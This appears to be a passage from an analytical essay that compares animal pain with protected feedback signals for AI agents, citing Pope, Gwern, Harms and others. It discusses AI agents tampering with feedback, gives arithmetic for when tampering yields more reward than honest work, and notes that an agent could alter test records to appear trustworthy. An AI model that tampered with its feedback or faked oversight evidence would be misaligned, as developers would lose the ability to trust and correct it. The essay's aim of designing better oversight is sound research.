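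Pope's argument also exposes a weakness in Gwern's two-level comparison. Natural selection gets one result from each life, whereas engineers can inspect an AI system and correct it many times during training. Pope cites a two-level training method whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later researchers got similar results after removing nearly all the inner computation. Engineers can therefore choose a different arrangement from the one that produced pain.

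*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from similar past cases. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* argues that part of his account is misleading about evolutionary history. If that criticism is right, researchers may not understand the human leap well enough to dismiss it as evidence.

Pope's test neither supports the comparison between pain and AI oversight nor rules it out, because nobody has established why animals can't switch off pain. If they lack a switch because they would have misused it, a similar cause could apply to AI. If no suitable mutation ever arose, the absence of a switch isn't evidence about AI, because engineers can easily give an agent access to its feedback by accident.

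Others still find evolution a useful guide to training. In an interview by Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms notes that people can understand what evolution shaped them to do without caring about it. He thinks current training produces a similar mismatch, because it rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources as well as for the intended goals. He proposes making deference to human control an AI's only objective. Although the comparison does not depend on pain, it gives a reason to doubt that an agent will share the aim behind its feedback.

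Pope and Alex Turner prefer to compare AI training with what people learn in a lifetime. Filan (2023) introduces this comparison as the focus of shard theory, a view of AI alignment on which Pope is a leading researcher. Turner and Pope argue for studying people in an essay that the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) released as an episode. They want to know how a person's experiences produce their values, and saying that natural selection favoured those values does not explain this.

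On this approach, how people behave when they have a switch for pain matters more than why evolution did not give them one. That behaviour may depend more on experience than on knowledge. Byrnes says he knows cocaine would produce intense feelings, but he has never tried it and the thought hardly tempts him. This fits Turner's view that an agent may know about tampering but not want to do it until training rewards a successful attempt.

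Learning within a lifetime depends on drives that evolution supplied. In Byrnes's model, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status partly because the steering parts of their brains reward different things. A language model has a different history, which includes training on an enormous amount of human writing. Human learning is probably a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, but researchers need to check which of its features an AI shares.

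### Would a flawless planner need protected feedback?

Gwern concedes that a flawless planner would not need pain to be painful, and neither would an amoeba in a dish, because it has no real choices to make.

The concession is reasonable for a planner that wants to avoid the damage. In the worker model, perfect foresight makes δ equal to 1. An agent that also cares about all the damage finishes a job only when b is greater than H, so it makes no mistakes for a signal to correct. But if it cares about only a tenth of the damage, it still wrongly finishes jobs worth between 3 and 30. Perfect foresight only raises the lower limit of that range from 0.6 to 3.

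Gwern's essay makes this point more generally. As the inner learner improves, it can rely less on the outer check, but removing the check is undesirable as long as the learner would settle on a different goal. Greater competence makes an agent better at pursuing its goals, but does not guarantee that those goals are the ones its designers intended.

Greater competence can even make tampering more attractive. By the earlier calculation, tampering gives a higher expected reward only if its chance of success exceeds the average reward for honest work. An agent that averages 0.6 from honest work and succeeds at tampering 30% of the time gets more reward by working honestly. If it improves until those figures are 0.9 and 95%, tampering gives the higher expected reward, though by only 0.05.

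An agent that has the intended goals needs less correction as it becomes more competent. Suppose tests catch every bad program but also fail 5% of good ones. If 20% of the agent's programs are bad, 24% fail, and about one in six of the failed programs is actually good. If only 1% are bad, about 6% fail, and about five in six of those are good. Engineers should therefore take a highly competent agent's objections more seriously, and may eventually let it correct some tests itself.

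It is hard to know when an agent has reached that point. Developers judge its goals and competence partly from test results and records of its behaviour. An untrustworthy agent that can alter these can appear to have earned more freedom. Protected feedback therefore remains useful as evidence even when the agent no longer needs it for learning.

### What the comparison can support

Pain is a good source of hypotheses for engineers. It suggests giving a monitor its own sensors, combining immediate interruption with later learning, and checking whether an agent can trigger the conditions that weaken a signal. It also shows that a protected signal can persist after it stops being useful. Engineers still have to test each idea on AI systems, because a mechanism that works in nerves may not work when the signal is a file of test results.

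Animals also show that intelligent agents can learn, explore and make long-term plans without direct control over an important feedback signal. An AI system therefore does not need such control to be capable. But this does not prove that engineers can keep a signal out of reach of an agent that is much better than people at finding weaknesses, especially since people have found drugs that suppress their own pain.

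As evidence that AI systems would misuse a switch, the absence of one in animals is weak. Suppose we begin with even odds that our ancestors would have misused a switch for pain. If they would have, we might put the chance that no switch evolved at 95%. If they would have used it well, the chance might still be 80%, because a suitable mutation may never have arisen. Learning that there is no switch raises the probability of misuse only from 50% to

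0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

That figure concerns our ancestors, and the differences between animals and AI make it even less informative about an AI agent. We can learn much more by testing the agent directly. Suppose an agent that tends to misuse access has an 80% chance of tampering in a realistic trial, and an agent without that tendency has a 5% chance. If we start with a 50% probability that the agent has the tendency, seeing it tamper raises that probability to 94%.
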